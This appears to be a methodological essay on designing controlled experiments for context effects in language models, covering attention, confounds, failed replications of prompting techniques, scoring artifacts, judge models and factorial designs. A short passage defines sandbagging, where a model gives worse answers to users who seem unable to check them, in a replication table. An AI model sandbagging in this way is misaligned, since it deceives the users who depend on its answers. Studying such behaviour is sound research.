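# Designing causal controls for context effects in language model experiments

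## What a context effect is and what changes when text is added

A context effect is a change in a language model's measured behaviour caused by changing the text around a request but not the request itself. The behaviour can be how often the model answers correctly, how often it refuses to answer, or how much reasoning it writes before answering. The context is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the request and any instructions, documents and earlier conversation.

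Context effects can be large. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five models the same 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, once alone and once after a long excerpt from Shakespeare's plays, which have no bearing on the mathematics. One of the five, gpt-oss-120b, solved 73.8 percent of the problems alone and 64.0 percent after the Shakespeare, where its written reasoning was about half as long.

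The common name for the loss of accuracy in longer prompts, "context rot", comes from *Context Rot*, a report by Hong, Troynikov and Huber published by Chroma, a company that sells retrieval software. The name doesn't specify the cause. A long prompt differs from a short one in several ways at once, as Liu (2026) points out in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*.

### How a model reads its context

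Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token in English, so 4,000 tokens are about 3,000 words. Different models split the same text differently, so a passage trimmed to 4,000 tokens for one model may be longer or shorter for another. The full request also contains formatting tokens, which mark the role of each message and where it ends.

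A model's context window is the most text it can work with at one time, including its own answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists 1,050,000 for GPT-6 Astra. Four thousand added tokens fill less than half of one percent of either window, so any harm they do is not caused by the model running out of room.

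To work out what comes next, the model takes weighted averages of information from the tokens so far, and attention is the computation that sets the weights. It gives every token a score, which is higher the better that token matches the current step of the computation. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu writes the share that falls to the evidence, the passage the model needs in order to answer correctly, in this form:

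$$a_E = \frac{e^{s_E}}{e^{s_E} + \sum_{j \neq E} e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_E$ is the score of the evidence, and the $s_j$ in the denominator are the scores of all the other tokens in the prompt.

In a hypothetical example, the evidence is a single token whose score exceeds every other token's by 8. It gets 98 percent of the attention among 50 other tokens, but 42 percent among 4,050. If its lead is 12 instead, it still gets 98 percent among 4,050 other tokens, but adding one token that scores as high as the evidence cuts its share to about half, even in the short prompt. The formula is therefore compatible with harm from the amount of added text and with harm from a few high-scoring tokens, and measurement is needed to find out which applies to a given model and task. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that, for one relevant token to hold a fixed share among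 N tokens, its lead must grow in step with the logarithm of N, which is about 2.3 points for each tenfold increase in length.

A real model computes many such sets of shares, so no single number measures "the attention" on a passage. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a small model with 28 layers and 16 attention heads per layer to pick the right document out of a collection. As the collection grew to 10,000 documents, or around a million tokens, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The larger collections also held more near misses for each query, so this drop combines the effect of more text with the effect of more competition from similar documents.

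The attention mask and position numbers also matter for experiments. An attention mask is a table that sets which tokens can draw on which others. Ordinary text generation uses a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Text placed before the evidence can therefore alter how the model processes the evidence, while text placed after it can alter only the processing of what comes later, such as the question. Each token also has a position number, normally its count from the start of the prompt, which the model uses to compute attention scores.

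In an ordinary prompt, more text means higher position numbers. Someone with access to the model's code can vary the two separately. Gollapudi and colleagues restarted the numbering at the start of each document and put the query at position 300, regardless of how many documents came before it. In one condition, Liu masked filler text but still counted it in the position numbers, so the evidence was thousands of positions from the question with almost no visible text between them.

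The position of text in a prompt has an effect separate from its content. According to *FocuSFT* (2026), tokens at the beginning and end of the context receive more attention than those in the middle, whether or not they are relevant. The first tokens also act as "sinks" that receive attention when no other token scores high.

In the last step, software draws the next token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns to every possible token. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's token scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature near zero nearly always yields the most likely token, and a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Outputs differ between requests by default, according to OpenAI's *Advanced usage*, so the same prompt can get a right answer once and a wrong one the next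 time. A fixed random seed makes outputs only mostly repeatable. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic tells users to leave out the temperature setting.

### One question and 4,000 added tokens

Suppose a prompt has two sentences: "The meeting has moved to room 214. Which room is the meeting in?" The first sentence is the evidence. An experimenter then adds 4,000 tokens of old office e-mail before the question. The placement matters because e-mail between the two sentences separates the evidence from the question, while e-mail ahead of both leaves them adjacent.

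| What changes | Short prompt | E-mail between evidence and question | E-mail ahead of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | about 16 tokens | about 4,016 | about 4,016 |
| Content | one fact, one question | the same, plus the e-mail | the same, plus the e-mail |
| Place of the evidence | start | start | about 4,000 tokens in |
| Distance from evidence to question | none | 4,000 tokens | none |
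| Competing passages | none | every e-mail about a room or a meeting | every e-mail about a room or a meeting |

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) used both layouts for this reason in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. Neither layout keeps the evidence at the same distance from both ends of the prompt, because any added tokens must go before the evidence, after it, or both.

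The length effect is the part of the change in behaviour caused by the number of tokens alone, with the meaning of the text, the position of the evidence and the competition held constant. Nobody can write a prompt that changes only the length, because any added tokens also have content. Researchers still dispute whether length alone does harm.

The content effect comes from what the added text is and how it reads, with length and position held fixed. Hong and colleagues found an unexpected content effect when they hid a sentence in a set of essays, and then in the same essays with all the sentences in random order. Averaged over the set-ups they tried, all 18 models did better with the shuffled version, although the length and the words were the same. This is in tension with their broader claim to have isolated the effect of input length, since the size of any loss they measured depended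 partly on the kind of text they used to add length. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), irrelevant text lowered the model's score for the correct answer, but the harm stopped growing at about 50 tokens and was about the same, within the margin of error, whether the text came before the query, after it or in the middle. In that experiment, the presence of the text seems to have mattered more than its amount or position.

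A position effect is a change in performance caused by moving the evidence within the prompt while keeping the text the same. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) reports a test of one Qwen model at fixed length, in which performance declined when the answer was in the middle of the context. Hong and colleagues placed their test sentence at 11 positions and saw no notable variation in performance. A position effect found on one task therefore does not reliably predict one on another.

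The distraction effect comes from added text that draws the model away from the evidence or the task. It is a special case of the content effect that depends on how the added text relates to the question. An e-mail about the cafeteria menu has content but hardly competes with the evidence. "The meeting is in room 310" is a rival statement, which competes directly because it gives a different answer to the question. Liu counted rivals in prompts that were all 2,048 tokens long. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, a single rival cut the probability of the correct answer to roughly a quarter of its value in the short prompt, and six or more cut it to about 3 percent.

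These four effects don't necessarily add up to the total change. A rival statement may hurt performance more in a long prompt than in a short one, or more when it is next to the question. The drop in performance then can't be divided into fixed shares for length, position and distraction.

### Confounds, chance and the limits of control

Suppose the model gets fewer questions right with the e-mail than without it. An experimenter who attributes this to length faces a confound, something else that changed along with the length and could have produced the same result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives an example from cultural psychology. Two researchers wrote their prompts in Chinese for simulated Chinese subjects and in English for simulated Americans, so any difference between the groups could have come from the culture or from the language. To separate the two, the researchers would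 have had to run each identity in each language.

Experiments on people deal with confounds by assigning the treatment at random, which balances age, mood and everything else, known or unknown, between the groups on average. With a language model, the experimenter can go further and ask the same model the same question in both conditions. Randomization is still useful, for example for deciding which e-mails go into which prompt. But it balances only factors that are separate from the treatment. Even if the experimenter randomly assigns each question to a long or short prompt, the long prompts will still have more content as well as greater length.

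Chance can also produce a difference between prompts. Suppose the model answers 80 percent of 200 questions correctly with the short prompt and 72 percent with the long one. Another 200 questions would have given slightly different figures, and the standard error measures how much a result typically varies between such samples. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 4.3 points. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the added text had no effect. Here it is about 0.06, which most researchers would call inconclusive. With 800 questions and the same percentages, the standard error halves and the p-value drops to about 0.0002. Neither p-value is the probability that the text has no effect, though p-values are often misread that way.

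Rodionov and colleagues report that models reasoned more briefly when Shakespeare was placed before the problem, with p-values below one in ten billion for all five models. P-values that small rule out chance, but they don't show whether the effect came from the length of the added text, its Elizabethan English or the problem's new position in the prompt. A further experiment narrowed down the explanation. The researchers took nearly finished reasoning that a model had written after added text, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write that stretch again with different amounts of text in front. The model ended its reasoning within the stretch 21 percent of the time with no added text, 26 percent with 128 tokens and 46 percent with 16,000 tokens. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the added text must have directly affected whether the model stopped.

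Other software sometimes adds text to the prompt an experimenter writes. For certain models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's interface inserts the size of the context window into the prompt and, after each tool call, a line with the number of tokens used so far. Padding the prompt would change that number. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, newer models such as Claude Fable 5 do not receive these lines.

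An experimenter who controls every token in a prompt still doesn't control what the model infers from them. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) tested how price affects a simulated shopper. They took 40 grocery products and varied each price in steps from zero to twice the usual level, changing nothing else in the prompt. When they asked the model what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost, it gave higher answers when the current price was higher, so the edit had changed more than the one price. The simulated demand curve rose before it fell, while demand among nearly a thousand human respondents fell steadily, as is usual. Stating the competitor's price in the prompt would hold that price fixed, but the model then gave it more weight than ordinary shoppers do. Gui and Toubia preferred to tell the model how the experiment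 varied the price.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that every edit to a prompt is a compound treatment, because any variable has to reach the model in some wording. The experimenter can specify the edited tokens exactly, but not how they change the model's reading of the prompt. After 4,000 tokens of the office e-mail, for example, a model may process the question about the room in ways the experimenter didn't specify, such as a search through an archive or the latest turn in a long correspondence.

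## What failed replications of prompt findings show

Replicating a finding about added text takes little more than pasting the same words into new prompts. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models*, did this for five techniques that earlier studies had reported to change how well models reason. They picked 150 tasks from each of five reasoning benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and checked all 750 by hand because benchmarks contain many faulty items. In CommonsenseQA, one of the five benchmarks, 10.9 percent of the questions had punctuation faults.

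Six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3) answered every task at temperature zero, first with the task unchanged and then with each technique's text added. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are now more useful for experimental method than for writing prompts.

| Technique | Added text | Average change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
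| Step-by-step instruction | "Let's think step by step" | 0 points | 0.80 |
| ExpertPrompting | a description of the model as an expert | +1 | 0.21 |
| Sandbagging, educated user | a biography of a highly educated user | −1 | 0.20 |
| Sandbagging, uneducated user | a biography of a user with little schooling | −1 | 0.27 |
| EmotionPrompt | a motivating sentence, drawn at random for each task | +1 | 0.74 |
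| Re-reading | the whole task a second time | a clear gain for both Llama 3 models, at most +2 for the others | below 0.001 for each Llama 3 model |

Sandbagging here means giving worse answers to users who seem unable to check them. Perez and colleagues reported it in 2022, but in the replication the models scored 0.1 points higher with uneducated users than with educated ones.

### How large an effect the replication could detect

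The largest gain from the step-by-step instruction was 8.67 points (p = 0.14), for the larger Llama 3 model on CommonsenseQA. With 150 tasks and an accuracy of 70 to 80 percent, the standard error of a difference is about 5 points, so a gain has to reach 9 or 10 points to be significant in an ordinary test. Most techniques that people use in practice would be worth having even if they gained half that much. The same instruction also cut the same model's accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 11.33 points (p < 0.05). But each technique had 30 combinations of model and benchmark, so chance alone would produce one or two results that extreme.

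Vaugrante and colleagues made the problem worse by using chi-squared tests that treat the two sets of answers as if they came from different tasks, although each model answered the same 150 tasks both times. A paired test uses only the tasks where the outcome changed. A gain of 8.67 percentage points is 13 tasks out of 150, but the published percentages don't show how many answers changed in each direction. If the instruction corrected 16 answers and spoiled 3, an exact paired test gives a p-value of about 0.004. If it corrected 40 and spoiled 27, the net gain is the same, but the p-value is about 0.14.

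The averages over all models and benchmarks are more informative. They use 4,500 answers per condition, which lowers the standard error to about one point, although this is only approximate because the six models answered the same tasks. A large average benefit from any of the first four techniques on these models and tasks would probably have shown up in these averages. Small benefits, and larger ones limited to one model or one kind of task, remain possible.

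### False findings, outdated findings and weak tests

A replication can fail because the original finding was false, because it held only for older models, or because the new test couldn't have detected the effect. The five techniques include a fairly clear example of each.

The EmotionPrompt study made a claim that its own data didn't support. In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) wrote eleven phrases based on psychological theories of motivation, such as "This is very important to my career", and added them to the prompts of six models. They reported a relative improvement of 115 percent on 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of difficult tests scored so that 0 matches random guessing and 100 matches a human expert.

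The 115 percent is the average of two increases. The mean score rose 17 percent on human-written prompts, from 10.16 to 11.92, and 213 percent on program-generated prompts, from 2.39 to 7.47. Both increases use only the best of the eleven phrases for each task, which will usually beat the original prompt even if none of the phrases has any effect. With the average phrase, the score on human-written prompts rose to 10.61, a gain of less than half a point, or about 4 percent.

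The technique did better with the generated prompts, where the average emotional phrase raised the mean score from 2.39 to 5.20. But the phrases seem to have recovered part of the performance lost by using poor prompts. GPT-4 scored 6.70 with the generated prompts alone, 14.67 with the average phrase added, and 22.69 with the human-written prompts and no emotional phrase.

Another problem is that the phrase that did best on BIG-Bench is a compound treatment. It also tells the model to give a confidence score and explain its main reasons, and the request for reasons may have caused the improvement. Li and colleagues had no placebo condition with a neutral sentence of the same length. They also had 106 people rate GPT-4's answers to 30 open questions, and reported an average improvement of 10.9 percent. The replication didn't test that result, because it used only tasks with a short correct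 answer.

The step-by-step instruction is different, because its original effect was too large to be an accident. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) reported that it raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on a set of arithmetic word problems. *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested the instruction on successive OpenAI models, using one set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. With the instruction, accuracy rose from 19.5 to 59.0 percent for text-davinci-003 and from 77.8 to 78.8 percent for ChatGPT, but fell from 93.4 to 92.9 percent for GPT-4o-mini.

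The likely reason is that the newer models already reason step by step. Xu and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT often wrote out its working on such problems without being told to, so adding the instruction hardly changes what the model does. The replication made this more likely, because every prompt told the model to put its final answer after a marker, which left room for reasoning in both conditions. GPT-4o wrote 531 characters on average without the instruction and 931 with it, and its accuracy was practically the same. Kojima and colleagues had themselves reported no gain on two of the five benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, so there was no gain to replicate on those.

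The replication tested re-reading on too few tasks to reliably detect the gains originally reported. Re-reading gives the model the question twice, which gets around the causal mask because every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Averaged over the original study's 14 data sets, it improved ChatGPT by about half a point without the step-by-step instruction and by just under two points with it. The replication tested GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on 750 tasks, which is enough to reliably detect only differences of more than 4 or 5 points. Its negative result is therefore little evidence for or against gains of the original size. Vaugrante and colleagues also misread the original study when they criticize it for using only 112 tasks. It ran 112 experiments, on data sets containing about 14,100 questions.

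Later evidence mostly supports the original finding. Xu and colleagues added a test on GPT-4o-mini to their paper, and re-reading scored higher in 21 of 26 comparisons, though only the gains on date questions exceeded 2 points. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports tests of repeating the entire prompt on Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. When the models were instructed not to reason, repetition won 47 of 70 tests and lost none. With reasoning switched on, its effect was neutral to slightly positive. We would expect this if reasoning gives the model another way to go back over the question, and the paper notes that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the request.

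The other two techniques don't fit any of these descriptions well, because the replication measured something different from the original studies. The main evidence for ExpertPrompting was that its answers won 48.5 percent of comparisons of overall quality, and an answer can be clearer or more thorough without being more accurate. The sandbagging result came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods. A model could agree with an uneducated user's misconceptions and still solve that user's arithmetic correctly.

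### How scoring can imitate a change in ability

Even a large and repeatable difference in accuracy may have nothing to do with how well the model answers. Kojima and colleagues scored StrategyQA by adding a closing phrase that leads the model to state its answer, then using software to pick out the first "yes" or "no". With one of the two closing phrases they tried, the step-by-step instruction raised accuracy from 12.7 to 54.8 percent, but with the other it lowered accuracy from 54.3 to 52.3 percent. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so a score of 12.7 percent almost certainly means that the software failed to find a "yes" or "no" in most of the answers.

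Added context can cause the same problem, because models tend to imitate the style of the text in their context. In the meeting room example, the model may answer "214" after the short prompt. After 4,000 tokens of office e-mail, it may answer "They've moved us to two-fourteen, see the note above". This is correct, but a program looking for "214" will count it as wrong. Suppose the model answers correctly 80 percent of the time in both conditions, but puts 98 percent of its correct answers in the expected form after the short prompt and only 88 percent after the long one. Its measured accuracy is then 78.4 percent after the short prompt and 70.4 percent after the long one. The 8-point drop looks like a loss of ability, and testing more questions would only make it look more certain.

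Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact*, tested how much of the sensitivity to wording reported in earlier work comes from scoring. They wrote 12 templates for each benchmark with the help of GPT-4o. The templates for multiple-choice questions differ in the wording of the instruction, in whether letters or numbers label the options, and in how the model should state its choice. Four small open models and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered questions from six benchmarks, with all 12 templates for each.

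Where they could, they scored each benchmark both by a conventional method and with a judge model. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions is likelihood scoring, in which the tested model writes no answer and software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as the next piece of text. For open questions, the conventional methods extract the final answer or count the words it shares with the correct one. The judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written answer, and decided whether the two answers matched.

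On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of one open model, Gemma-2, ranged across the templates from 25 percent, which is chance with four options, to 90 percent under likelihood scoring. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with likelihood scoring and half a point with the judge model. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which is arithmetically impossible with so small a standard deviation; 1.7 points would fit.) Two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, also varied far less with the judge, so the improvement isn't only due to newer models being steadier.

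Model rankings also became more stable, as measured by the average rank correlation between pairs of templates. This average is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open models | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open models | 0.42 | 0.74 |
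| GPQA Diamond | 4 open models | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The paper's headline figure for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, is 0.90, but that includes the three commercial models. Almost any template will rank a much stronger model above a much weaker one. The four open models are closer in strength, and their ranking still depended a good deal on the template.

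The multiple-choice comparison has its own confound. Replacing likelihood scoring with a judge model changes both the scoring method and what is scored, from a set of probabilities to a written answer, so either change could explain the gain in stability. NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, is a cleaner comparison because both methods score written answers. Its word-counting method gives "Fifty years" half marks when the correct answer is "50 years". The conventional scoring for MATH, which uses algebra software to recognize equivalent expressions, was already as stable as the judge, so a judge model isn't always necessary.

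Much of the apparent sensitivity therefore came from scoring, at least for average accuracy. Individual answers still changed between templates. Hua and colleagues had three students mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Only 73 percent of the questions got the same mark every time, and on GPQA Diamond only 52 percent did. The averages were steadier under better scoring because roughly as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

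Scoring doesn't explain every large swing in accuracy either. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 can tell what a person in a story falsely believes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to zero when an object in the story was placed on a box instead of in it. That edit changes the situation as well as the wording, and the drop is far more likely to reflect a real failure to follow the story than a scoring problem.

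### What judge models get wrong

Using a judge model introduces further errors. Vaugrante and colleagues tried several judging prompts from earlier studies and found that the task often influenced the verdict, so the prompts had to be very precise and specific to each task. They gave their final judge only the two answers to compare, without the question, and checked the results by hand.

Researchers usually test a judge model by measuring its agreement with people. In the study by Hua and colleagues, the judge's overall agreement with the students was 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, it was 0.67. The students agreed with one another only slightly more on that dataset, so some of its answers have no clear mark. Results can also depend on which model is the judge. When Gemini 2.0 Flash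 judged its own answers to ARC-Challenge, its accuracy varied across templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. When GPT-4o-mini judged Gemini's answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. For the other six models, the two judges gave nearly the same results.

An overall agreement rate between a judge and human graders can hide differences in the judge's error rate between conditions, the errors that matter most for a context experiment. If the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct answers in both conditions, the difference between the conditions shrinks a little. If it rejects 2 percent after a short prompt and 10 percent after a long one, perhaps because the later answers are wordier, it creates a difference. To detect this, researchers can have people check a sample from each condition without knowing which condition an answer came from, then calculate the judge's error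 rate separately for each. The judge shouldn't see the added text either, or the text may affect the judge as well as the model.

A judge model's scores can also be accurate but measure too little. Li and colleagues used two judge models on TruthfulQA, one for whether an answer was true and one for whether it was informative. With one emotional phrase in the prompt, the open model Vicuna went from 77 percent true answers to 100 percent, but its informative answers fell from 32 percent to zero. A model can avoid false answers by giving no information, so the truth score alone would have made this look like a large gain in honesty.

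### Effects that cancel out in the average

In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Wharton School's "Prompting Science" reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) ran every GPQA Diamond question 100 times per condition on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The prompt began with "Please" in one condition and "I order you" in another.

Switching between the polite and the less polite opening changed GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole benchmark. With 100 runs per opening, sampling noise can't explain a 60-point gap, even allowing for these being the most extreme questions in the set. It is less clear whether politeness explains it. Two equally polite openings might have changed accuracy on other questions just as much, and only a rewording baseline could rule that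 out.

The results of the same experiment depend heavily on the standard for success. GPT-4o does well above chance if it only has to get a question right in most of its 100 runs. In most conditions, it barely beats random guessing when every run has to be right. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer also lowered scores, which could mean the answers were worse or only harder to score.

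### Causes of failure and their signs

Lin uses the term "measurement phantoms" for artifacts of method that look like psychological findings. Lin's list of common failures includes reporting only the best case and not recording the model's version, which makes the experiment impossible to repeat if the provider silently updates the model. Several causes can be present at once, as with EmotionPrompt.

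| Cause | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the best of many prompts | The average over all the prompts shows a much smaller gain | EmotionPrompt: 115 percent against about 4 |
| A poor baseline | A plain prompt does better than the "improved" one | Emotional phrases added to machine-generated prompts |
| Compound treatment | The added text also asks for something else that could help | The emotional phrase that requests reasons |
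| Newer models | The effect shrinks from one model generation to the next on the same questions | The step-by-step instruction on school mathematics |
| Silent model update | The same model name gives different results on different dates | Any study that omits the version and date |
| Too few tasks | The margin of error includes both zero and the original effect | Re-reading on GPT-3.5 |
| A different outcome | The replication scores something the original didn't claim | ExpertPrompting: accuracy instead of overall quality |
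| Rigid scoring | More answers are unreadable in one condition, and the effect goes away on rescoring | Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge |
| Judge error | The effect depends on the judge, or people overrule it more often in one condition | Gemini 2.0 Flash judging its own answers |
| Opposite effects that cancel | The average doesn't move, but repeated runs show large differences on single questions | "Please" against "I order you" |

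## Turning a claim into conditions and contrasts

The claim "Long contexts make the model refuse more" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what the long context contains, what short context it is compared with, or which requests the model refuses. The type of request matters because refusing more often would be an improvement if the requests were harmful but a fault if they were harmless.

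A testable version of the claim specifies its conditions and a contrast. A condition is one version of the prompt given to the model. A contrast is the difference between two conditions, or between two such differences, that answers a stated question. One version is that, on 500 harmless questions about locks and alarms, the model refuses more often after 4,000 tokens of neutral text than when it gets the question alone. Another is that it refuses more often after a 4,000-token transcript of a conversation about burglary than after the neutral text. The first claim is about length and the second is about content, and either could be true without the other.

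Experimenters should measure the comparison condition, even when theory seems to predict its result. Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favor a group because they have read more about it. The models read statements about two animal communities and picked a teammate from one of them. One community had 18 desirable and 8 undesirable statements, and the other had 9 and 4, so the proportions were the same. GPT-4o picked the smaller community 5 percent of the time. When both communities had 13 statements in the same proportions, it picked the same community 37 percent of the time, a contrast of 32 points. Assuming an even choice as the baseline would have given 45 points, 13 of which must have an explanation other than the amount of text.

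### Potential outcomes and versions of a treatment

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing potential outcomes, the results that the same unit would show under each condition. Let $Y_i(a)$ be 1 if the model refuses request $i$ under condition $a$, and 0 if it answers. The effect of the burglary transcript on request $i$, compared with neutral text, is $Y_i(\text{transcript}) - Y_i(\text{neutral})$. A patient either takes a drug or doesn't, so a medical researcher never sees both outcomes for one patient at one time.

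With a language model, the experimenter can observe responses to the same request under both conditions. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment that paired each prompt with an edited copy, one polite and one not, sent both to GPT-4 Turbo and compared the lengths of the responses. When the outcome is refusal, each request has a probability of refusal under each condition, because the model's output is partly random. A contrast compares the averages of these probabilities over all requests.

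Seeing both outcomes solves the problem of missing data, but the potential outcomes framework also requires the treatment to be well defined. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of survey respondents simulated by a GPT model, therefore goes too far in concluding that such experiments don't need the framework at all.

*Causal Inference* (2025) explains this requirement as half of the "stable unit treatment value assumption". One half is that treating one unit doesn't affect another unit's outcome, which experimenters can ensure by starting a new conversation for every request. The other half is that the treatment doesn't come in several versions. In practice, it is enough that all versions produce the same outcome, a weaker condition that Yang and colleagues call by its established name, "treatment variation irrelevance".

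Breastfeeding is an everyday example of how it fails. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out that some mothers who start breastfeeding stop within three months, and some supplement it, so "starting breastfeeding" doesn't correspond to a single infant weight at three months. "Adding 4,000 tokens" has the same problem, because the shuffled and unshuffled essays that Hong and colleagues used had the same length but different effects.

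Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the literature on causal inference:

- Specify the treatment more narrowly, until the remaining versions can be expected to act alike. "4,000 tokens of office e-mail placed before the question" is better than "a long context".
- Write several versions and show that the effect is stable across them.
- Settle for the average effect over a stated set of versions, and work out when that average is meaningful.

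*AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (Ben-Michael and Branson, 2026) describes a further difficulty with using text in experiments on people. Whether a social media post contains profanity depends on its words, so the same post can't exist both with and without it. A researcher can't estimate the effect of profanity with everything else about the post held fixed, because one of the two outcomes never exists. For the same reason, a prompt's length can't change without something else about the prompt changing too.

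Their solution is to hold fixed a chosen set of features, written $\phi$, and not the whole text. The effect is then

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(1, \phi) - \mu(0, \phi)\right]$$

where $\mu(1, \phi)$ is the average outcome for texts that have the attribute and the features $\phi$, $\mu(0, \phi)$ is the average for texts that have the same features without the attribute, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over a chosen population of texts. The features can't describe the text completely, because then no two texts would match. Whatever they leave out can still differ between the two groups and become part of the measured effect.

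The choice of texts also involves a trade-off. A random sample of real posts is representative, but the posts with profanity will tend to be about different topics from those without it. Texts built to differ in one attribute avoid this confound, but the result may not hold for other texts. Ben-Michael and Branson give the example of a bystander experiment that used four professionally produced videos of a crime. The videos varied the race of the people involved while keeping the location and much else the same, but the conclusions rest on only four videos.

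### An invented example with four conditions

Suppose an experimenter asks a model the 500 harmless questions about locks and alarms under four conditions. The burglary transcript is the target text, the added text whose effect the experiment is meant to measure. The figures are invented.

| | No burglary content | Burglary content |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | Bare request: 20% refused | Transcript condensed to 200 tokens: 37% |
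| Long prompt | 4,000 tokens of neutral filler: 28% | Full 4,000-token transcript: 45% |

Comparing the full transcript with the bare request gives the naive effect, 45 − 20 = 25 points. This is a compound treatment, because the prompt has become longer and has also acquired a new subject. The other two conditions separate the two changes:

- The padding effect is 28 − 20 = 8 points.
- The content effect in long prompts is 45 − 28 = 17 points.
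- The content effect in short prompts is 37 − 20 = 17 points.

The padding effect and the content effect in long prompts necessarily add up to the naive effect, because the filler condition cancels out. The new information comes from the fourth condition, which shows that the content has the same effect in short prompts as in long ones.

This is a two-by-two factorial design, which tests every combination of two factors, here length and content. Its main advantage over changing one factor at a time is that it can detect an interaction, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. The interaction here is the difference between the two content effects, (45 − 28) − (37 − 20) = 0.

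Now suppose the model had refused 60 percent of the requests after the full transcript. The content effect would be 32 points in long prompts and 17 in short ones, so the interaction would be 15 points. There would then be no unique way to divide the naive effect of 40 points between length and content. If length is added first, it accounts for 8 points and content for 32. If content is added first, it accounts for 17 points and length for 23. The experimenter should report the content effect separately for each length, because the average of 24.5 points would be wrong for both.

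An interaction is also harder to measure than a simple contrast, because it combines the sampling error of four conditions. If the conditions are independent and each has 500 requests, the standard error is about 3 points for the content effect in long prompts and about 4 for the interaction. An observed interaction of zero is therefore compatible with a true one of up to about 8 points in either direction. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the simple contrast would take nearly twice as many requests.

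The four conditions also leave some confounds. Condensing the transcript removes detail as well as length, and the summary may state outright what the transcript only implied. A fifth condition, the 200-token summary with 3,800 tokens of neutral filler, would change the length but keep the wording of the burglary content. The bare request is also 200 tokens shorter than the request with the summary, so adding 200 tokens of filler to it would make a closer match. The choice of filler matters too, because text that is neutral for one task may not be for another.

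### Why an interaction can depend on the scale

Suppose instead that the burglary content raises the refusal rate from 5 to 10 percent in short prompts and from 50 to 67 percent in long ones. Whether the content has a larger effect in long prompts depends on how we measure it. The odds of refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing, so a refusal rate of 10 percent means odds of 10 to 90.

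| Measure of the content effect | Short prompts, 5% to 10% | Long prompts, 50% to 67% | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 5 | 17 | Larger effect in long prompts |
| Ratio of the two rates | 2.0 | 1.3 | Smaller effect in long prompts |
| Ratio of the two odds | 2.1 | 2.0 | About the same effect |

All three are standard measures, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives a separate formula for the interaction on each. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, if both factors affect the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one scale. In the first invented example, the interaction is exactly zero in percentage points, but the content multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.3 in short prompts and 2.1 in long ones. A claim that length and content don't interact is therefore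 incomplete unless it specifies the scale.

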